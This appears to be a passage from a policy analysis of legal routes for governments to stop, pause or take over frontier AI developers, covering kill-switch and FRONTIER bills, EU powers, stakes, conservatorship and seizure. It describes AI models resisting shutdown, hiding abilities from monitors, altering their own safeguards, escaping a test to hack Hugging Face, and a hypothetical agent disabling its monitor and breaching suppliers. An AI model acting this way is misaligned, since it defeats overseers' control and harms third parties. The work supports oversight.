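On the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shorter bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could order developers to take these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

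The Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
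- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

Waiting for an incident gives officials firmer evidence than a forecast and protects companies from a stop based on speculation. The drawback is delay, which varies with the type of danger. Officials could act fairly early on loss of control, because a model that resists shutdown triggers the power even if nobody has been hurt. They could act only very late on misuse. If a terrorist group used a model to develop a pathogen and the model followed its instructions, the Secretary would probably have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act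 as soon as the risk was foreseeable.

An order under the Kill Switch Act must be proportionate to the incident. The measures the bill lists all apply to models that are already running, and it does not mention training runs. The list is not exhaustive, so Homeland Security might try to halt a training run, but the developer would have a good argument against it. A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and logs and confirm that it has complied, and the department must then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, no conditions for lifting them and no standard of proof.

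### The same incident under both bills

Suppose a released model, working as an agent for a logistics company, switches off the software that monitors it and breaks into several suppliers' networks. Nobody is hurt, and the damage so far is $5 million. The developer and the model are large enough for both bills to apply.

Homeland Security could act at once because the model has subverted a monitoring mechanism. Commerce would have to judge that the model could foreseeably contribute to a far larger incident, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Officials might also learn of the break-in late, since the Kill Switch Act gives the developer 15 days to report it. In this example, a supplier calls the government the same afternoon, and both departments serve orders the next day, which is day 0 in the table.

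| Day | FRONTIER Act (Commerce) | AI Kill Switch Act (Homeland Security) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect, without advance notice if the Secretary records why | Order takes effect; the developer preserves weights and logs and notifies users |
| 2 | | Last day to petition the department, which does not suspend the order |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy | |
| 7 | | Last day for the department to answer; silence counts as refusal |
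| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing | |
| 40 | Last day for Commerce to rule, if the company asked on day 10 | |
| 45 | Order lapses unless a final order replaces it | Order continues |
| 60 | | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review |
| 135 | Final order lapses unless renewed, if issued on day 45 | Order continues |

Under the FRONTIER Act, if a company asked Commerce for a hearing on day 1, Commerce would have to rule by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse within a week of the ruling unless a final one followed. Even then, no judge could review the evidence for about a month. The Kill Switch Act would apparently let the company go to the appeals court immediately, but the order would stay in force until the court ruled, even if that took a year, unless the court or the department suspended it. A law that combined the FRONTIER Act's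 expiry dates with the Kill Switch Act's early access to a court would protect companies best, and neither feature would delay a first order.

Those first weeks matter more than the later stages. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and Fable 5 was offline for only 18, so most disputes would probably end in a negotiated fix before a final order was due.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as drafted. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other law from authorising a restriction on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. In the logistics example, the developer could argue that only Commerce had the power to act.

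### What disobedience would cost

A company that defied a Commerce order would pay up to $10 million per violation for each day. If it defied Homeland Security, it would pay up to $20 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. A full year of maximum fines would total about $3.7 billion for a single Commerce violation and $7.3 billion for defying Homeland Security, so a developer with annual sales above those figures would take in more each day than it paid in fines.

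The leading developers are well past that point. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. The Commerce fine would take roughly 18 per cent of that and the Homeland Security fine 36 per cent. A company just large enough for the Kill Switch Act to cover, with revenue of $500 million a year, earns about $1.4 million a day. For each day it defied an order, the maximum Homeland Security fine would take more than two weeks' revenue. The fines are therefore weakest against the companies whose models are most likely to prompt an order. Total revenue somewhat overstates the incentive to defy an order, because a company that switches off one model can move many of its customers to another.

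Besides fines, the FRONTIER Act sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs others to. Executives at a company that can easily afford $10 million a day in fines would probably worry more about prison. The Act also lets the Attorney General get a court injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty of its own, but it lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to go to court.

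### Whether the Kill Switch Act fits the cases behind it

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses two recent problems: the July escape in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". It is doubtful whether the emergency power would have covered either.

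OpenAI could have argued that the July escape was part of structured testing, since it began in a test. The government's best reply is that a model's conduct no longer counts as testing once it breaks into somebody else's computers. The bill gives this reply some support, because it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court could plausibly accept either reading. The developer's is somewhat closer to the text, while the government's is closer to what the sponsors say they want. Congress could remove the ambiguity by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

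Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also saw a gap after July and wanted to add language on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill's emergency power already covers development, with no exception for tests, so under the bill Commerce could have acted in July if it had judged the risk to be catastrophic.

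The June case fits the Kill Switch Act even less well. Researchers had reported a jailbreak, but no model had resisted shutdown or escaped, and nobody had reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires, so Homeland Security would have had no covered incident to act on. Commerce would have had a better case under the FRONTIER Act, though Anthropic could have replied, as it did at the time, that less capable models could find the same flaws.

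### Which models the bills would reach

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists.

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations no longer tracks capability very well. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Commerce could not use section 8 against a model below the threshold, however dangerous it was. If Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was among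 those models, the bill would have given the government no power over it in June beyond the export law that it used. Nor would the bill have stopped the government from using that law, because the exclusivity clause protects only frontier models as the bill defines them.

The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. But a company can train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation), and the small model's total appears to start from zero. The bill extends an order to models distilled from a model covered by that order, but this has no effect on small models if no order is in force.

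The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet it also tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, so they are a reason to lower the threshold, which would take an act of Congress.

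The Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold in money, covering systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time at 40 per cent of peak speed, or $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so the two thresholds are not far apart at those prices. But "developed" is broader than "trained" and may include failed runs and experiments, so the Kill Switch Act could cover models that the FRONTIER Act does not. Homeland Security would also have to update the Act's definitions every year, and could broaden or narrow them.

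A company's spending is another possible test. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating the company rather than the model, and the FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, with heavier auditing duties for developers that spend at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over three years. Senator Mark Warner's July bill on testing before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026) uses capability instead, covering any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health.

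A compute threshold makes most sense for duties that apply in advance, such as registering with an agency, because companies need to know whether they are covered. It makes much less sense for a stop order, which officials issue against a single model after seeing evidence about it. The finding of catastrophic risk already separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Congress could keep the 10^26 threshold for reporting duties and let Commerce stop any model that meets the risk test.

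### The rest of Congress

The House bills have made little progress. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on 23 July. Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would start amending it that month. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

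An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would apply earlier in a model's life. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The Energy Department would test advanced models, which the bill also defines by 10^26 operations, and a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model. A developer that deployed anyway would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not explicitly require models to pass the tests, so it is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

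The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled on 23 September, would make a pause the default until a regulator exists. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Officials would not need evidence against a particular model to stop it, and a company could not restart by persuading them that the risk was low. This avoids the delay of gathering proof, but the length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress and the president set up and staff the new department. Opponents of either the department or AI could prolong the pause by holding up appointments.

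The bill with the best prospects in the autumn had no published text. It was being negotiated by John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal resembles what Anthropic asked for in June, but the reported power covers only releases. The negotiators had not settled how strong that power would be or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to be required to work with government experts.

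*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year, but reported that the senators disagreed over how far it should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

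Two senators tried a faster route in September by asking for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought it for the AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes as a kill-switch bill. Warner sought it for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). An objection is weak evidence about a bill's support, since it shows only that one senator was unwilling to skip the normal debate. The president's views are a bigger obstacle. Lau and colleagues report that in September Trump called warnings about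 AI safety a "hoax" and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Trump could veto a law that let officials order a stop, and he could fire the secretaries who would hold that power under the two House bills.

Meanwhile, states have acted mostly on other matters. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Florida, however, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida won, a judge would have stopped frontier development without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would not affect generally applicable laws, so a suit based on such a law might survive.

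### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, equal to 60 days of the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine.

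The EU AI Act's threshold is also less likely to miss capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less if its capabilities are comparable. Anthropic's efficient training methods would therefore not by themselves keep a model outside the Act's scope.

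The EU's power is weaker before a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the exemption covers the tests from which AI agents escaped in 2026. The Commission may soon test that argument. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over those escapes, possibly this month. A recall would remove a model only from the European market, and its developer could keep training it and selling it elsewhere.

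A British proposal would let ministers order a data centre to shut down in an emergency. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would regulate large data centres and let ministers give regulated companies binding directions on national security grounds. An explicit shutdown power would go further. Because it would apply to data centres rather than models, it would need no compute threshold and would work equally well against a training run or a released model, whoever had developed it. But it would affect only computers in Britain, and unless the order could single out particular machines, it would also cut off every other customer in the data centre.

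## How a state could take ownership or control of a developer

A government that wants to direct a developer's work, not just stop it, has to gain a say in the company's decisions, compel it to take government orders, or build its own developer.

The US government has become used to owning shares in private companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired stakes, in industries from chips to nuclear energy. Earlier administrations mostly bought stakes during crises. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* lists a failing bank in 1984, General Motors and several banks in 2008 and 2009, and the airlines during the pandemic. It notes that officials generally meant to hold those stakes only until the crisis had passed.

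A state's control over a company can depend little on how many shares it owns. The US government had the most power over General Motors when the company needed its next loan. In March 2009, when the government had lent GM money but did not yet own it, the Obama administration forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner. That summer the government acquired about 61 per cent of the shares and promised to stay out of daily management.

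### Shares, from 5 per cent to half

In August 2025, the US government acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 per cent stake, for $8.9 billion, much of it grant money it already owed the company. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but got no seat on the board. Under the voting agreement, it must support management's board nominees and proposals and oppose all others, with few exceptions, according to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*. A government that held shares in an AI company on the same terms could not use them to start, pause or release a model.

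The government may even have lost influence over Intel through the deal. The grants had depended on performance milestones, and LPE Project argues that the administration abandoned that oversight when it converted the grants into shares. Trump could still pressure Intel, but he could already do that before the deal. Two weeks earlier, he had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign.

Sam Altman has suggested a smaller government stake in OpenAI. The company was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman pitched the idea to Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to contribute similar stakes (Decrypt's *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026)). Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little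 interest in such ideas, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. The OpenAI stake was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

Altman presented the offer as a way to share the profits of AI with the public. It would do little else, because the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns 26 per cent of the company, appoints the whole board. A holder of 5 per cent would choose no directors, even if its shares had voting rights.

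The stake could still affect releases, because it would give the officials who clear them a financial interest in the decision. If a new model raised OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public's 5 per cent would gain about $6 billion. The offer became public on 2 July, six days before the administration let OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 widely. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder may come to protect established companies. That danger would be greatest if only one developer handed over shares, which is perhaps a reason to prefer Altman's version, in which all the leading developers would do so.

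Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June 2026, would transfer half the shares of the leading AI companies to a public fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee it. The fund would pay Americans a 5 per cent annual dividend, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them, and the government would take equity only in the AI part.

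*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ownership mechanisms by whether they redistribute AI's economic gains and whether they strengthen public oversight. Altman's offer would redistribute a little of the gains but would not strengthen oversight. Sanders's bill attempts both, since it would give the government full voting rights and board seats, according to *Wind of change* (betterthanrandom). The seats matter more than the shares at a company like OpenAI, where owning half the shares would not otherwise give the government any directors.

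According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, the bill would also prevent shareholders from holding directors liable for putting the bill's goals ahead of profit. Public directors could then vote to delay a lucrative release without fear of a lawsuit. They would need enough seats, or enough support from other directors, to win that vote or to order a new training run.

### A golden share

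The government took a different kind of stake in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It received a single "golden share" with no claim on profits. The share means US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, close certain plants early, or reduce the roughly $11 billion of promised investment.

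Officials used this power within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick told its chief executive that the administration would not allow it. A power to veto a shutdown therefore works much like a power to order continued operation.

A golden share in an AI company could require the government's consent for any training run above a certain size, for a general release or for publishing weights. Officials could then prevent a start or a release simply by not giving consent. They could pause a run already under way only if the terms required fresh consent to continue it, for instance at each checkpoint. They could not order a run the company did not want unless it had promised that run in advance, as US Steel promised its investments.

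The difficulty is getting the company to agree. US Steel and Nippon Steel agreed because the president could block their merger on national security grounds, and a developer with no merger pending has less reason to. Foreign investment might give the government some leverage. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates were among those leading OpenAI's autumn round. The government can review some foreign investments in sensitive technology and attach conditions, though a passive minority stake may fall outside its authority. It had more leverage over Anthropic in June, when Fable 5 could not go back online without a licence from Commerce.

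### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct companies without the state owning them. When national defence requires it, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, though a fine that size is trivial for a frontier developer. Past governments have used the Act mainly for physical goods such as metals and medical supplies. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report large training runs, until President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

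In February 2026, the Department of Defense threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to change its terms of service, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. The writer distinguishes three demands the department might make. The simplest is access to an existing model, which loses its value quickly because better models appear within months. The next is access to each new model as it arrives. The hardest is a model that does not exist yet, such as a version of Claude trained to stop refusing certain military tasks.

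Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, which gives a developer an argument against that last demand. The argument is weaker if the developer already sells customised models to businesses, since a version with fewer refusals could count as another customisation. It is stronger against an order for an entirely new frontier model. jhallard also objects on practical grounds that officials could not specify the product, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its intelligence.

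The Act is more promising as a way to reallocate computing power. Under the allocation rules, officials can direct a company to stop producing an item or to put its facilities to another use. They could reserve a data centre for a government training run, which would in effect pause any run it displaced. In the civilian market, the president would first have to find that the resource is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. Advanced chips might meet those conditions. The Act is poorly suited to a pause ordered purely for safety, because the allocation power is meant to secure supplies for defence. It also has no specific provisions on releasing models, so officials could probably get early access for themselves but would struggle to justify keeping a model from everyone else.

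### Why the president needs Congress for a seizure

The Act originally also let the president requisition property and condemn it, meaning take it compulsorily and pay for it. Those powers lapsed in 1953.

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had decided the main case on seizure without a statute. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his general powers as president rather than the procedures Congress had provided. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize the mills.

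Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. No statute clearly allows a president to seize an AI company today, and the owners would argue that the lapse of the old condemnation power shows Congress did not want the president to have such a power. But several justices in the majority left room for presidential action in a graver emergency, and the president's lawyers could cite their opinions.

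*Youngstown* protects the owners of an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers. The Court ruled on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure, and the companies got their mills back. In eight weeks, officials could copy a developer's weights, learn its training methods and carry out much of a training run. A judge could return the company and order the government to delete its copies of the weights, but officials would still know the training methods, so the owners would need an injunction within days of the seizure.

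### Conservatorship

In a conservatorship, a government agency runs a company without buying it. On 6 September 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that were close to collapse. Congress had created the agency less than six weeks earlier and given it the power to take over the rights of each company's shareholders, directors and officers. Both boards consented. The agency replaced both chief executives, and the Treasury promised financial support in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares. Both companies were still in conservatorship 17 years later.

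A conservator with the same powers over an AI developer could start, pause and release models, because it would hold every power that the board and executives had held. It would also have broad discretion in using them. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted that the housing agency could act in what it reasonably thought was the public's interest, even when that did not serve the companies' interests. A conservator that kept a profitable model offline for safety reasons would want the same protection.

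No existing law provides for this. Congress chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and had regulated them for decades, while frontier developers are ordinary companies. A new law would have to name the agency that takes control and the conditions that allow it to do so. Insolvency would be a poor trigger, because a developer may be most dangerous when business is going well. A finding of catastrophic risk like the one in the FRONTIER Act would fit better, although courts would probably want stronger evidence for taking over a company than for suspending one model.

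A government that puts a developer into conservatorship does not buy its shares, but it might still owe money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and temporary control can count as a taking. In 1951, the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine that it ran for several months during the Second World War to avert a strike, and awarded the owner about $2,200 for losses the government had caused. A court would award far more if a conservator withdrew a leading model while rivals kept selling theirs. Shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac brought such claims and lost, partly because a regulator already had the power to take over those companies. AI companies' shareholders invested when no regulator had that power over their companies.

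### What buying or condemning a developer would cost

Congress could also authorise the government to buy a developer, or to take it by eminent domain if the owners refused to sell. Eminent domain covers shares as well as land. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation but does not otherwise limit what the government may seize. Courts usually set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

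The starting price for Anthropic is its stock market value. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion when its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Those figures imply about 18 billion shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave a share price of $119.68 on 3 December, at which the whole company would cost about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI's price is less certain because it comes from a private funding round.

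| What the government buys | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| All the shares, at 30 per cent above the latest price | $2.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 51 per cent of the shares | $1.1 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| Control that the 51 per cent brings | About a quarter of the votes | No power to appoint directors |

The second row includes a premium because buyers of listed companies usually pay one, and Porcaro expects that shareholders would ask a court for one. Even without the premium, Anthropic would cost about three times the $700 billion that Congress authorised for the 2008 bank rescue, and nearly a third of what the federal government spent in 2025. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 per cent, it would pay almost $100 billion a year in interest. It could later sell the company, so the purchase price overstates the final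 cost to taxpayers if the company keeps its value.

The last row reflects how the two companies are organised. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders own nearly all of its economic value, but one special share, called Class F and held by a company for the founders, has 50.1 per cent of the votes. A government that bought everyone else's shares would have at most 49.9 per cent of the votes, and one that bought 51 per cent of those shares would have about 25 per cent. A second special share, Class T, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint most of the directors.

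Porcaro therefore asks what would happen if the government condemned only the two special shares, which together elect the entire board. The board could replace the chief executive and rewrite the safety policy, so the government would control what Anthropic trains and releases while the public kept its shares.

Neither special share has a claim on the company's value, so Porcaro thinks compensation might be far below the price of the whole company, though not zero. At Google's parent, Alphabet, shares without votes trade at only a slight discount to those with them, which suggests that investors do not pay much for votes. But Alphabet's founders control the company however other shareholders vote, and outright control is worth more. Ordinary shareholders would also sue over any fall in the value of their holdings, though their case would be weaker because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation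 and had told investors that the Trust might act against their economic interests. Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure. A sensible government would not count on getting Anthropic cheaply, but the possibility gives it a stronger bargaining position than the $2.2 trillion price suggests.

If it survived in court, Sanders's bill would avoid compensation entirely, because the government owes nothing for property it collects as a tax. Forkast's *The 5% Gambit* describes the bill as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the companies' stock that would create a $7 trillion fund. The companies would argue that a compulsory transfer of half their shares, with votes and board seats attached, is a taking rather than a tax. If the courts agreed, the government could owe compensation close to the value of the fund.

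### Contractor-run laboratories and a new state project

A government could instead own the laboratory and hire somebody else to run it. Sixteen of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way. The government owns the site and equipment and pays for the research, while a university, a company or a partnership employs the staff and manages the work under a contract.

In an AI version of this arrangement, the government would own the data centre and the weights, and a developer or a new non-profit would train the models. Officials would start a training run by funding it and adding it to the contractor's programme of work. A contracting officer could pause a run by issuing a stop-work order, which can halt all or part of the work for 90 days under a standard clause for federal research contracts. If the contract gave the government the weights, officials would also decide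 whether to release the models. They could do all of this without proof of danger. However, a contractor can decline to bid or to renew, and it would keep full control of any models it trained privately.

Congress could take a developer's computers and weights by eminent domain and then hire the developer's existing team to operate them. Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer did something similar in 1952, when he asked the presidents of the seized steel companies to stay on as managers for the government.

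A new state project, with its own staff and computers, would give officials the clearest authority. No private owner would have to agree or receive compensation, and Congress could write the rules for starting, pausing and releasing models into the law that created the project. The project would need annual funding and a great many chips, which the government could get faster by using its priority powers under the Defense Production Act. But it would begin without a frontier model or the people who know how to make one. In 2026, jhallard wrote that Meta still had not regained a place among the leading American labs, even though it had money and experience and had hired top researchers from rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

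Both approaches give officials authority only over the government's own models. Private developers could keep training and releasing theirs. To control all frontier models, a government would still need a licensing law, stop orders or a ban on private training.

### What a takeover cannot compel

No form of takeover can make the staff stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California, where the leading developers are based, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor.

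jhallard argues that this could defeat the purpose of a takeover. In the essay's imagined case, officials force Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The company delivers the new version, but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior alignment researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors begin to worry about political interference, so the company struggles to raise money for the computers it has already promised to pay for. The government guarantees those debts and demands board seats in return. It also wants more classified work, which requires security clearances and so divides the staff. As the value of their shares falls, employees who had joined for the money leave too. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

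This thought experiment involves one unwilling company whose rivals are hiring. If the government took over every leading developer at once, employees would have fewer places to go, at least within the country. Some might also prefer to work for the state, particularly in an emergency they believed was real. The essay's point about money is more convincing. Many of the most important researchers are already very rich, so a retention bonus may not change their minds.

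Pay would still matter for the rest, and some routes make it harder to offer. Federal law caps the salary the government will reimburse a contractor at well under $1 million per employee, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Under Sanders's bill, a company would have to give the government half of any new shares it issued, including shares issued to pay employees. It would apparently have to issue $2 billion in shares to give its engineers $1 billion.

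The researchers may also become easier to replace, because AI agents already do much of the research work at OpenAI. A government that seized the weights and computers would also get the agents, which could not resign as human researchers could. It would still need people to choose the research direction and notice when a run was going wrong.

Losing staff would affect some decisions much more than others. A handful of engineers can halt a training run or cut off access to a model. Releasing a finished model takes more people, because somebody has to operate it and respond to misuse, and training a better one requires most of the original team. A takeover is therefore least reliable for starting new frontier models, which is the one thing a government cannot achieve with stop orders and licences.

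### What Congress has asked about nationalisation

Congress has not authorised any of these takeovers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, would require the Energy Department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could evade human control.

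The department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and update it every year. The department could recommend nationalisation but not carry it out. The clause would probably strengthen a company's case against a president who acted alone, because it would show Congress asking for advice on a power it has not yet granted.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a comment by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously but points out that it does not require developers to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally. The department could ask for such information, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone taking steps to begin a large training run, but officials would first have to know about the run. They could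 therefore advise Congress on whether to nationalise a developer without having seen its most advanced model.

The table shows what officials could decide under each route. Where a route needs a new law, the answers apply only if Congress passes that law and the courts uphold it.

| Route | What it requires | Start a model? | Pause it? | Release it or hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake on Intel's terms | The company's agreement | No | No | No |
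| Golden share | The company's agreement | Can forbid a run, but order only one already promised | Only if the terms cover runs under way | Can hold back, not release |
| Defense Production Act | Existing law and a national defence need | Can put a government order first; doubtful for a new kind of model | Perhaps, by reassigning computers | Early access for the government; little power over public release |
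| Half the shares under Sanders's bill | A new law | If public directors can win a board vote | Same | Same |
| Conservatorship | A new law, and possibly compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purchase or condemnation of full control | A new law and payment | Yes, if enough staff stay | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Funding and a willing contractor | Yes, for the laboratory's models | Yes, for the laboratory's models | Yes, if the government owns the weights |
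| New state project | A new law and funding | Yes, once it has the staff and chips | Yes, for its own models | Yes, for its own models |

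## How starting, pausing and releasing would work in a state-owned project

A government that owns a frontier project can start a model without persuading a company and stop it without first proving that it is dangerous, but the government needs its own procedures for these decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for an imagined US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, and considers only how to make it less dangerous.

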